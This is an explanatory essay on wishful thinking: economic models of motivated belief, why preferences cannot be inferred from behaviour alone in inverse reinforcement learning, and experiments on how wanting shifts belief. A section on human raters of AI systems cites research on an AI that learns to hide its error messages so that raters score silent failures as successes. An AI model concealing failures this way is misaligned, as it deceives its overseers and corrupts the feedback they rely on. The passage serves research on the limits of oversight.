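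Further tests may distinguish the two patients, depending on how the wish works. If it multiplies the wishful patient's odds only once, both patients put the probability that the lump is harmless at about 4% after three such results. If it acts again on each result, her odds are 27 to 64, so she still puts the probability at about 30%. A patient who merely distrusted the test would react weakly to both good and bad news, whereas a wishful patient would react weakly to bad news and overreact to good news.

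A wish can also change a belief abruptly if a patient has two explanations to choose from. Suppose her symptom has lasted a month. One doctor says symptoms last that long in 20% of harmless cases and 80% of serious ones. Another says 60% and 20%. If harmless and serious causes are initially equally likely, the overall probability of the symptom lasting a month is 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.4 under the second. A patient who adopts whichever explanation fits better will follow the first doctor and put the probability of a harmless cause at 0.2.

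In the model, a patient's wish makes an account seem to fit better if it favours the state she prefers. When f is 1.4 times as large for the harmless state, she still follows the first doctor, and her belief that the state is harmless has risen slightly to 0.26. At 1.6 times, she follows the second doctor and her belief is 0.83. A patient who averaged the two accounts would move only from 0.53 to 0.56 over the same range. An observer who wrongly assumed that the first patient was averaging would infer a ratio of 6, instead of 1.6, from her belief of 0.83. An observer therefore has to know how a person handles competing explanations to infer the strength of a wish from a belief.

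### A wishful thinker who chooses like an accurate one

In many economic models of wishful thinking, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but find it costly to believe things that the evidence doesn't support. The economists Caplin and Leahy proposed a model of this kind in 2019, and Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, generalised it. For each option, the person adopts the belief p that maximises

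E_p[u] − (1/λ) KL(p‖q).

E_p[u] is the utility she expects from the option if she believes p, and q is the accurate belief. KL(p‖q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far p departs from q. It is the average of log(p/q), weighted by p, and is zero when the two agree. The number λ sets how easily she bends her beliefs, with a larger λ meaning a smaller penalty for distortion. The model describes the compromise that a taste for hope and a taste for accuracy would produce, though nobody calculates it consciously.

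At the best compromise, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one state to another. This is true when p is proportional to q × exp(λu), which is the motivated-belief formula again, with exp(λu) as f. To find what the option is worth to her, write Z for E_q[exp(λu)], the average of exp(λu) under the accurate belief. Then log(p/q) equals λu − log Z, so the divergence equals λE_p[u] − log Z. Dividing this by λ and subtracting it from E_p[u] leaves

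(1/λ) log E_q[exp(λu)].

Taking a logarithm and dividing by a positive number don't change the order of the options. She therefore ranks them by E_q[exp(λu)], as would a person with perfectly accurate beliefs whose utility was exp(λu) instead of u.

Suppose λ is 2 and a gamble is worth 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7, or about 2.92. The wishful thinker believes her chance of winning is 0.3 × 7.39 / 2.92, or 0.76. After subtracting the penalty for distorting her belief, the gamble is worth 0.535 to her. An accurate believer with the same utility u would value it at 0.3.

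Now someone offers her a sure 0.5 instead. She turns it down and gambles. An accurate believer with utility exp(2u) would do the same, because the gamble gives him an average utility of 2.92 and the sure 0.5 gives him 2.72. He gambles because he cares a lot about the best outcome. Moving from 0.5 to 1 adds 4.67 to his utility, while moving from 0 to 0.5 adds only 1.72.

A friend who wants to advise the gambler has to decide which of these people she is. If she is a wishful thinker, the gamble is really worth 0.3 to her and she should take the sure 0.5. If she has accurate beliefs and a strong taste for the best outcome, the gamble is better by her own standards. (The wishful thinker also enjoys her hope while she waits for the result. If that enjoyment counts towards how well her life goes, the gamble is worth somewhat more than 0.3 to her, though nobody could tell how much from her choice.)

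Watching her choose at different stakes doesn't help. In the table, what the gamble is worth if she wins changes, while the chance stays at 0.3 and λ stays at 2.

| Worth of a win | Smallest sure amount either person would accept instead | Wishful thinker's belief that she will win | Accurate believer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
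| 2 | 1.42 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The two people accept the same sure amounts at every stake, but their beliefs differ more as the stakes rise. Burgh and Melo also conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two kinds of person, but that choices combined with beliefs may. The table also suggests asking people about their beliefs when the stakes are low, because a wishful thinker's belief is then close to accurate.

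How far this result extends depends on the model's assumptions, one of which seems odd. The gambler has a separate belief for each option, as if she could think her chances were good while considering the gamble and poor while considering the sure thing. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) assumes instead that a person settles on one belief and then acts on it. She makes the same choice under either assumption, because the best pair of belief and option is the same whether she starts her search with the beliefs or with the options. But what she ends up believing is different. Offered a sure 0.5, she gambles and believes her chance is 0.76. Offered a sure 0.6, she takes it, has no further reason to hope, and believes the chance is 0.3. An accurate believer would say 0.3 both times, so an observer who can ask about beliefs could look for a belief that changes with the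 sure amount.

The choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence matters more. Burgh and Melo also consider a penalty based on the squared difference between p and q. With the same weight on accuracy, the gambler would believe her chance was 0.51 and value the gamble at about 0.41, so she would take the sure 0.5. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025), distortion carries no penalty up to a limit and is impossible beyond it. A person who can at most double any probability would believe 0.6, value the gamble at 0.6, and turn down the sure 0.5. Experiments would have to establish which penalty, if any, roughly describes what people do.

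Burgh and Melo prove that a matching accurate believer exists for a wide class of costs, but that believer has a fixed utility for each prize only with the Kullback–Leibler cost. With the other costs, the utility of a prize depends on which option it belongs to. With the squared cost, for instance, a wishful thinker ranks options by their average utility plus a bonus for how much the utility varies, and in general no fixed utility for each prize reproduces that ranking. An observer who saw enough choices could then rule out an ordinary accurate believer, but not an accurate believer who likes variety in the possible results for its own sake.

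Fear creates the same difficulty. Augias and Barreto note that their model is the mirror image of one economists use for people who worry that their own estimates may be wrong. Such a person evaluates each option with a belief tilted towards bad outcomes. With the same numbers, she would treat the 0.3 chance as about 0.05 and value the gamble at 0.15, the same value that an accurate believer who strongly dislikes risk would give it.

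Augias and Barreto apply their model to preventive treatment. Refusing treatment offers both the best possible result, staying well without the expense, and the widest range of results. Both features attract wishful thinkers, so they need stronger evidence from an information campaign before they accept treatment. A health agency that read their refusals as a considered taste for risk would conclude that it should leave them alone, though some might want the treatment if they judged the danger accurately.

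### When any goal fits the behaviour

The gambler's choices fit at least two explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that without assumptions about how a person reasons, her behaviour fits every possible goal. They model a person as a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and errors. An observer has to infer the reward function from her behaviour alone.

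The proof takes one line. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations of this empty kind, which they call degenerate. Applied to the gambler, the first is that she wants nothing, and her planner makes her gamble regardless. The second is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for every action she takes and 0 for every other. The third is that she is perfectly irrational, with a reward of −1 for everything she does and a planner that always picks the worst available action. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which she wants the opposite and pursues it exactly backwards.

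More observation can't rule these out, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest loss any helper could cause.

People normally deal with such possibilities by applying Occam's razor, which favors simple explanations. Scientists can't strictly rule out that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but a law without that exception is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They argue that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

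An explanation fits if running its planner on its reward function produces the gambler's behaviour. A program for the explanation is therefore also a program for the behaviour, with a line or two added, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are close to this minimum because they need only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines, such as "give 1 to whatever she does". Observing thousands of people doesn't help, because the same argument applies to a longer description of their combined behaviour.

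A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what a person will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to define what counts as a mistake, which cultures disagree about and individuals change their minds about. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part, based on examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

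The conclusion largely holds even if the conjecture is false. If a sensible explanation were as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity would still give no reason to prefer it. The reversed explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original, so the observer can hardly use simplicity to decide whether the gambler wants to win or to lose. The observer also can't use it to distinguish the wishful gambler from the accurate one with unusual tastes, because both programs contain the same exponential, applied to her beliefs in one and to her rewards in the other.

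The argument depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the sensible explanation, making it the shortest, but the language's designer would already need to know which explanation was sensible.

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't learn from behaviour alone. One example is that someone who groans after losing a bet wanted to win it. An observer needs only a few of these assumptions to exclude absurd explanations. The wishful gambler's case is harder, because neither explanation of her behaviour is absurd and there may be people who fit each one.

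### Fixing one side to learn the other

Economists who infer goals from sequences of choices have a similar problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) consider a person who can be in ten situations, with two possible actions in each. Her behaviour supplies ten independent probabilities, but by their count, her rewards, her patience and her beliefs about what each action leads to involve 211 numbers. One solution, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, perfectly fits anything she does. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants exactly what she does.

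An observer who already knows either a person's beliefs or their values can sometimes infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who clearly want to win the game. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, economists could use where they served to infer how they thought each serve would affect their chances. The observer can't do the same with the patient with the lump, because how much she values reassurance is part of what he wants to know.

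More often, economists fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and then infer rewards. This can work well for people who soon discover their mistakes, such as drivers who are too hopeful about a short cut. Researchers inferred what travellers want from 110 million trips on Google Maps, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But the assumption rules out wishful thinking. If someone decides not to have a lump examined because wishful thinking convinces her it is harmless, economists using this method will infer that she has a taste for risk.

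Even when a person's beliefs are accurate, her behaviour may not fully reveal her values. Suppose someone adds a bonus to her rewards for arriving in a certain situation and takes the same amount away when she leaves, adjusted for her impatience. Her best plan stays the same, so her behaviour can't show whether the bonus was there. But if circumstances change, people with and without the bonus may act differently. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can remove this ambiguity by watching two people with the same rewards who face different circumstances or differ in patience. The observer must know what those differences are, but he doesn't know what wishful thinkers believe about their circumstances.

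Some questions have the same answer under every explanation that fits the observed choices. Rawat and Rust cite proofs by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that certain predictions about changed circumstances are reliable even when rewards and beliefs remain uncertain. For example, a shop might be able to predict how customers will respond to a new price without learning why they buy. Advising people requires knowing more about why they choose as they do. For the gambler offered a sure 0.5, the two explanations lead to the same prediction but opposite advice.

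### Changing the stakes and measuring beliefs

An experimenter can keep the evidence fixed and change what a person stands to gain. If the person's belief changes, the evidence can't be the reason. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* describes an experiment with this design, in which participants judge which of two urns a computer has drawn a ball from. In some rounds they earn more if the ball came from a particular urn, while the contents of the urns stay the same.

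Under the formula for motivated belief, if a person's odds are 1 to 4 when she has nothing at stake and 3 to 4 when she does, then f is three times as large for the outcome she wants. This assumes that her wish multiplies her odds, that she reports what she believes, and that the stakes don't also make her think harder. Experiments would have to show whether people's beliefs shift this way. The design is hard to use outside a laboratory, because nobody can vary how much a patient wants to be well.

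A substitute is to ask people with different stakes about the same evidence. An observer might show a patient's scan to both the patient and a stranger. But the patient may know things about her body that the stranger doesn't, so the difference between their answers could reflect information as well as hope.

The problem of the wife's bets also arises when economists measure beliefs. They often pay people for accurate forecasts to encourage care, but the payment is itself a bet, and it may be worth more to her if her husband recovers. Tsakas proposes asking about a *proxy* instead. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial without knowing it and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Researchers ask the wife how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which he received, so her feelings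 don't distort her bets on it.

Suppose she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo and 30% on the drug, and he is equally likely to get either. If he recovers, the probability that he got the placebo is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. If he doesn't, it is 0.90 / 1.60, or about 0.56. Only one pair of recovery rates produces both answers, so the researchers can calculate her 10% from them. Where no trial exists, they can tell her that a doctor predicts recovery but has an even chance of being a charlatan, then ask how likely the doctor is to be a charlatan given each outcome.

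This is a clever solution to the problem of stakes, but it assumes that she reasons consistently, and a wishful thinker may not. Suppose her wish triples the odds she gives recovery in each group, raising her beliefs to 25% and 56%, while she still accepts that the groups are equally likely. The researchers can then infer from her answers the 25% that she actually believes. But if she forms her two answers soberly and the wish affects only her overall view of whether he will recover, the researchers will infer 10% and miss the distortion. Tsakas says that researchers can adapt the method to people who don't follow Bayes' rule if they have other data on how those people learn. Here, they would need data on how wishes affect that learning.

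### Modelling the bias

An observer can describe a bias mathematically and infer its strength together with the person's goals, instead of measuring beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in 2015 for people who plan only a short way ahead, and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to weight immediate rewards so heavily that people abandon their own plans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this work as showing that the usual allowance for random error can fail when people keep making the same mistake.

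Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit can walk home by either of two routes, one of which passes a tobacconist. She never goes out of her way to visit the shop, but she goes in when she happens to pass it. A program that allows only for random error cannot easily account for this pattern. One that includes hyperbolic discounting can explain it by inferring that she wants to quit but is tempted by immediate rewards.

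The method works in this case because the bias produces a pattern in her choices that stable goals would not easily produce. Wishful thinking need not produce such a pattern. In the model with the Kullback–Leibler cost, a program could fit every choice equally well by assuming a strong wish or none, so its answer would depend on the prior probabilities it started with.

Other researchers have tried to infer beliefs and goals together without singling out one bias. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites several such attempts, including Reddy, Dragan and Levine's work on inferring what people believe about the effects of their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of these methods, so each must rely on some assumption about how people reason. One assumption they mention is that people are nearly rational, apart from random error. Another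 method teaches a program how people plan from examples where the goal is already known. This is safer if people plan the same way when they have more to hope for. For example, a gambler's caution with small stakes would be a poor guide to her belief that she will win a large prize.

Adding detail about human psychology can help, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that this relies on researchers building in the information by hand. The paper studies how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred goals are wrong too. The gambler example gives some idea of the answer for wishful thinking, since setting λ to 0 when it is really 2 is enough to reverse the advice.

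### Modelling what raters believe

People who judge AI systems often see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies this problem and includes the example of a system that hides its failures. A rater who sees no error message has to guess whether the task succeeded, and her score reflects that guess.

Suppose a rater scores a silent result 1.8 points above a visible error. If she believes that silence means success with probability 0.9, she must value success at 2 points more than failure. If she believes the probability is 0.6, she must value it at 3 points more. The score determines only the product of probability and value, but a developer who knows that she believes 0.9 can divide 1.8 by 0.9 to recover the 2 points. If the system has learned to hide errors, so that silence means success only 30% of the time, its silent results are worth only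 0.6 points more than a failure by her own standards. A developer who used her scores without correcting for her belief would keep rewarding silence as though it were worth 1.8 points more.

Knowing what raters believe isn't always enough to work out what they value. If two different outcomes always look the same to a rater, and she always considers them equally likely, her scores show only the average of what they are worth to her, and more ratings won't reveal the value of each. *When Your AIs Deceive You* examines when such ambiguity remains, and how much harm results if the developer is slightly wrong about the raters' beliefs.

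In practice, no developer has an exact model of what raters believe, so Lang and colleagues introduce a weaker requirement, *belief model covering*, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Roughly, the developer's model must be able to represent the rater's beliefs and values, but needn't match them exactly. However, a richer model also allows more explanations of the same scores.

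Wishful thinking complicates the division in the example, because the rater's belief then depends on how much she values success. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 0.5 that silence means success. A developer who assumes she believes this will divide 1.8 by 0.5 and conclude that success is worth 3.6 points to her. But if she is a wishful thinker with λ equal to 1, valuing success at about 2 points raises her belief to about 0.88, and multiplying the two also gives about 1.8.

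The developer can solve for her values in either case, but only after settling on λ. He could estimate λ by giving her tasks whose results he already knows, varying how much she has at stake in the outcome, and asking how likely she thinks success is. The estimate would be only as good as his grounds for thinking that her hopes affect her beliefs in the same way when she rates the system's real work.

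## Experiments on how wanting affects belief and choice

To correct for a rater's hopes, a developer needs to know how strongly hopes affect beliefs. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this by asking people questions with known answers while varying what they stood to gain or lose. Other experiments leave wishes out and test whether people's choices stay the same when only the question changes.

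### Checking bad news for longer

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked students to test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up, using a paper strip that never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, while others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The students who took the result as bad news waited longer before accepting it and were more likely to repeat the test.

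Their wishes seem to have affected how much evidence they collected, as Byrnes's account of motivated search would predict. But a young person who feels well has another reason to double-check a bad result. Suppose she thinks she has a 5% chance of being deficient, and the test is right 90% of the time. After a bad result, the probability that she is deficient is only 32%, so checking again is sensible. After a good result, she can be more than 99% sure that she is healthy, so she has little reason to test again. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) points out that patients may likewise seek a second opinion on a dire diagnosis because it is rare, not because they dislike it.

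### Separating wishes from expectations

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that the same problem affects much of the research on political bias. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs. If each side finds fault with studies that contradict its views, either difference could be the cause. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist should suspect her scales if they show a negative weight for a sample.

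Tappin had earlier worked with Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay on a way to separate the effect of wanting something to be true from the effect of already expecting it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked Americans which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win, then showed them polling results. Many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win, so a poll with Trump ahead was welcome but contradicted their expectations. People changed their beliefs more after welcome polls than after unwelcome ones. Whether a poll matched their expectations made little difference.

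This is good evidence that desire matters separately from expectation. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people a preferred candidate, and the two candidates' supporters may have differed in other ways, such as how far they trusted polls. Such beliefs are also hard to measure. Tsakas uses the example of Democrats and Republicans forecasting a presidential election to show that paying people for accuracy can give misleading results, because they may value money differently depending on who wins.

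In 2024, the economist Michael Thaler published an experimental design that removes the effect of prior beliefs. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on political topics, and had each person give an answer she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than hers, and had to judge whether it came from a source whose messages were always true or one whose messages were always false.

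She believed that a truthful source and a lying one each had a 50% chance of saying "higher". The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so the message should not have changed her opinion of the source, whatever she believed beforehand. People nevertheless trusted the source more when the message suited their party.

The design relies on people giving their true midpoint. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the truth is higher than her answer, she should give a 60% chance that a source saying "higher" is truthful. Still, the design leaves much less room for innocent explanations than comparing how two parties judge the same study.

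Thaler also used the method to test whether people trust news merely because it is pleasant, using questions on topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality. He found no sign that they do. So the health rater might be glad to hear that most people with a symptom recover, but be no more inclined to believe it. She may have a stronger motive to believe a claim if it concerns her own symptom or supports her side in an argument.

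Even when wanting causes a difference in belief, people may have applied Bayes' rule correctly. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2024), in *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible*, propose that adopting a goal gives people new feelings, which they treat as evidence. Two people with the same initial beliefs and the same facts could then reason correctly to opposite conclusions, because their goals gave them different feelings. Melnikoff and Strohminger report five studies that support the model. If they are right, the mistake is in trusting the feeling. The person who remembers that insects would disgust him whatever he valued has avoided this kind of mistake.

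### Wishful thinking under threat

In the first experiment of *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. In each round, one of the two directions meant a possible electric shock. If the patch really tilted that way, the person had a one-in-three chance of being shocked within the next eight seconds. Each person had set the strength of the shock beforehand, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain.

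Participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers earned more money, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. The researchers kept changing which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the comparison. Participants were right about 4 percentage points less often when the patch tilted in the dangerous direction.

Four more experiments took place online and used money losses instead of shocks. In one, people judged which way a series of eight patches mostly leaned. In another, they judged whether a display of 100 dots had more red or blue dots. The last column of the table gives accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones, so a positive number indicates wishful thinking.

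| Task | People | What they could lose or miss | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| One tilted patch | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| Eight tilted patches | 426 | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| Red and blue dots | 407 | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| One tilted patch | 300 | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 |
| One tilted patch | 300 | Missing a gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

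In the first four experiments, the gap was wider when the pattern was harder to make out. In the experiment with shocks, it was about 8 points for the hardest patches and about 2.5 for the others. People in that experiment also reported their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and it shifted by a similar amount. So the threat seems to have affected more than the answers they gave when they had to guess.

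The last two rows come from a single experiment with 600 people. Half began with £16 and lost 50p each time a bad pattern appeared. The other half began with nothing and gained 50p each time a good one appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the group facing losses showed wishful thinking. The group that could gain leaned slightly towards pessimism.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the second group were hedging. Someone who answers "no gain" and is right misses the 50p but may win the accuracy bonus. People facing losses could hedge too, by answering "loss". If some did, the true amount of wishful thinking was larger than the 14 points measured.

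The contrast between losses and gains may also explain why earlier research found so little. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed experiments on wishful thinking in 2007. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the two reviewers found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but not that wanting an outcome makes people more confident in it or leads them to give it a higher probability. In later experiments with money prizes, one researcher found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, another found none, and an attempt to replicate a positive result found pessimism instead. Nearly all of these experiments offered people something to gain.

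Krizan and Windschitl's distinction matters for rating data. A person who thinks two outcomes are equally likely can predict the one she hopes for without being more likely to be wrong. A rater who can't tell which of two medical answers is right may click on the pleasant one while believing that the chances are even. Her belief is accurate, and she would say 50% if the company asked her for a probability, but her click records a preference for the pleasant answer.

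Engelmann and colleagues argue that losses affect people differently from gains because losses make them anxious. People who faced losses reported more anxiety than those who hoped for gains, and in two of the experiments the more anxious people showed somewhat more wishful thinking. But the correlation was weak, and changing the frame from losses to gains altered people's excitement even more than their anxiety. The experiments therefore give better evidence that threats affect wishful thinking than that anxiety is the reason.

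### What paying for accuracy did

If people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, a larger reward for accuracy should make them more realistic. Engelmann and colleagues raised the reward from €1 to €20 in the shock experiment, from 10p to £8 in the next, and from 5p to £10 in the two after that.

The larger reward did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when more money was at stake, but they became no more accurate. The patch vanished after 150 milliseconds, so they could not examine it any further, however hard they tried. In the second experiment, wishful thinking about a threatening pattern cost people about 87p on average when £8 was at stake.

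The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Among those who said they sometimes counted, wishful thinking fell when the reward for accuracy was larger. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed hardly any wishful thinking, whereas those who never counted were right 73% of the time. This suggests that paying for accuracy reduces wishful thinking when it leads people to get better evidence. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to count, and the reward had no clear effect on wishful thinking across the whole group.

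Paying raters a bonus for picking the correct medical answer might help if they can look up the symptom, but might do little if they have to judge from the two answers alone.

Raising the threat also had little effect. A possible loss of £5 made people more anxious than a loss of 10p, but it widened the gap in accuracy by only about 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the model with the Kullback–Leibler cost, a stake 50 times as large should distort beliefs far more. Engelmann and colleagues suggest a model like Burgh and Melo's, in which distortion carries no penalty up to a limit, and make the limit depend on how clear the evidence is.

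The result also undermines the idea of asking people about their beliefs when the stakes are low, because a stake of 10p produced most of the distortion. An observer would need to ask people who have nothing at stake.

### Before and during the weighing of evidence

A wish could affect a judgement before any evidence arrives, or while a person is weighing it. Gesiarz and colleagues tried to distinguish these effects with a game. On each round, 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and had to decide whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked. Each person had "invested" in one kind of factory and, whatever they answered, won points for being in that kind and lost points for being in the other.

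People said 53.7% of the time that they were in the factory they hoped for, more often than they really were. They watched fewer items before reaching the welcome conclusion than the unwelcome one, and a smaller share of those items had to support it. They mistook 31% of unwelcome factories for welcome ones and 25% of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second group of 92 people showed the same pattern.

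To find out how the wish worked, the team used the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of quick decisions between two options. It treats a decision as a point moving along a line between two boundaries, one for each answer. Each new piece of evidence moves the point one way or the other, with some random noise. When the point reaches a boundary, the person gives that boundary's answer. The *starting point* is the point's position before any evidence arrives, and the *drift rate* is its average speed towards one boundary.

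Suppose the evidence is perfectly balanced. Put the boundaries at a distance A on either side of zero, and set the noise to have a variance of 1 per unit of time. If a wish moves the starting point a distance x towards the welcome answer, the probability of reaching that answer is

(A + x) / 2A.

If the person instead starts at zero but the wish adds a drift v towards the welcome answer, the probability is

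1 / (1 + exp(−2vA)).

A more cautious person has boundaries further apart, because she needs more evidence before she answers. The table uses 0.2 for both x and v.

| Distance to each boundary | Chance of the welcome answer with a shifted starting point | Chance of the welcome answer with a biased drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A person may lean towards good news before reading any evidence, or give good news too much weight while reading. These two biases look identical when people decide quickly, but waiting for more evidence weakens the first and strengthens the second. A rater should therefore take her time if she has only the first bias, but taking longer makes matters worse if she also has the second. The patient who dismissed half of the unwelcome reports had the second bias, and she was further from the truth after twenty reports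 than after ten.

The two biases also affect response times differently, which lets researchers estimate them separately. Gesiarz and colleagues compared six versions of the model, and the version with both biases fit best. The shift in the starting point was tiny, at 0.512 on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is neutral. With balanced evidence, it would produce the welcome answer 51.2% of the time. The estimates showed a bias in the drift for 87% of people and a bias in the starting point for 62%.

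### Whether people see what they want to see

A biased drift could mean that people perceive the evidence differently when they want something. An earlier brain-imaging experiment seemed to show this. Thirty people judged whether a blended picture contained more of a face or a scene, after a teammate had bet on one of the two. Whatever they answered, they gained 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. They also earned 10 cents for a correct answer.

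Participants leaned towards the picture their teammate had bet on. When an opponent made the bet, they wanted it to be wrong and leaned the other way, so they were not just repeating a word they had read. In a drift-diffusion model of their decisions, both the starting point and the drift shifted towards the picture they wanted. Activity in brain areas that respond differently to faces and scenes shifted in the same direction.

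Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*. They point out that a tendency to favour one response could grow stronger during a decision, which would look like a biased drift even if the person saw the picture accurately.

In one experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes and said which was faster. The eyes track a moving object at roughly the speed the person perceives, so eye movements give a second measure of what people see. When the experimenters paid more for one answer, people gave that answer more often, but their eye movements didn't change.

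The payments make this experiment a weaker test of wishful thinking. People earned 10 cents for correctly saying that one dot was faster, but only 1 cent for correctly saying that the other was. Someone who cared only about money should have given the better-paid answer whenever she thought it had more than a 1-in-11 chance of being right, even if she had no wish for either dot to be faster. In the shock and factory experiments, the answer people wanted to be true paid no better than the other.

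*Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023) compares the effects of rewards with those of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Rewarding people for calling lines "long" or "short" shifted their answers. A separate test, in which people reproduced the lines, indicated that the illusion had changed how long the lines looked but the rewards had not. Researchers can therefore separate what people see from what they answer, but the rewards in this study depended on which answer people gave.

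Wolf and colleagues have a better argument about where people look. In another of their experiments, 60 people searched for faint digits in two places, one of which usually had more valuable digits. People tended to look closer to the valuable place, and they were better at spotting digits near where they looked. After allowing for this, the team found no sign that value improved people's vision. With ambiguous pictures, such as one that can be a duck or a rabbit, people's gaze moved shortly before their perception changed. Making people look at a particular part of a picture generally affected what they saw.

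The samples were small, with 16 and 24 people in the experiments on ambiguous pictures, and the team preregistered only the digit experiment. Gaze also doesn't easily explain the results with tilted patches, because the patches vanished before people had time to look elsewhere. But the gaze explanation fits what Byrnes says about wanting and search. A person who looks only at the encouraging part of a scan can report exactly what she sees and still be misled by her wish. In that case, making her look at the rest of the scan would help more than asking her to be honest.

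### Choices that depend on the question

People can also choose inconsistently when they don't want any particular fact to be true. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large prize. The psychologists later asked them what each bet was worth.

Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $4 and another offers a 20% chance of $18. Both pay $3.60 on average. Many people would choose the first but name a higher price for the second, a pattern called *preference reversal*. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, nearly three-quarters of the 173 students did this every time they chose the safer bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the reversal by using real money and ruling out other explanations, but it persisted.

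One explanation is that people think more about the amounts of money when asked for a price, and more about their chance of winning when asked to choose. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question makes prominent. If people had already preferred one bet and only had to report that preference, they should have ranked the bets the same way in both questions.

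An observer could easily mistake a constructed preference for a motivated belief. If a woman says the 20% chance of $18 is worth $5, an observer who assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to her will infer that she thinks her chance of winning is 5/18, or 28%. This may look like wishful thinking, but Lichtenstein and Slovic told people the odds. If she then chose the safer bet over this one, she would seem to have the opposite bias. So even a perfect correction for wishful thinking would leave it unclear which bet she prefers. The same problem could arise when a company has raters both score answers and compare them in pairs.

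### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. But on 3 of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead.

People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise, they went on to explain why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*. (Later researchers have tried it on people who compare answers from AI systems.)

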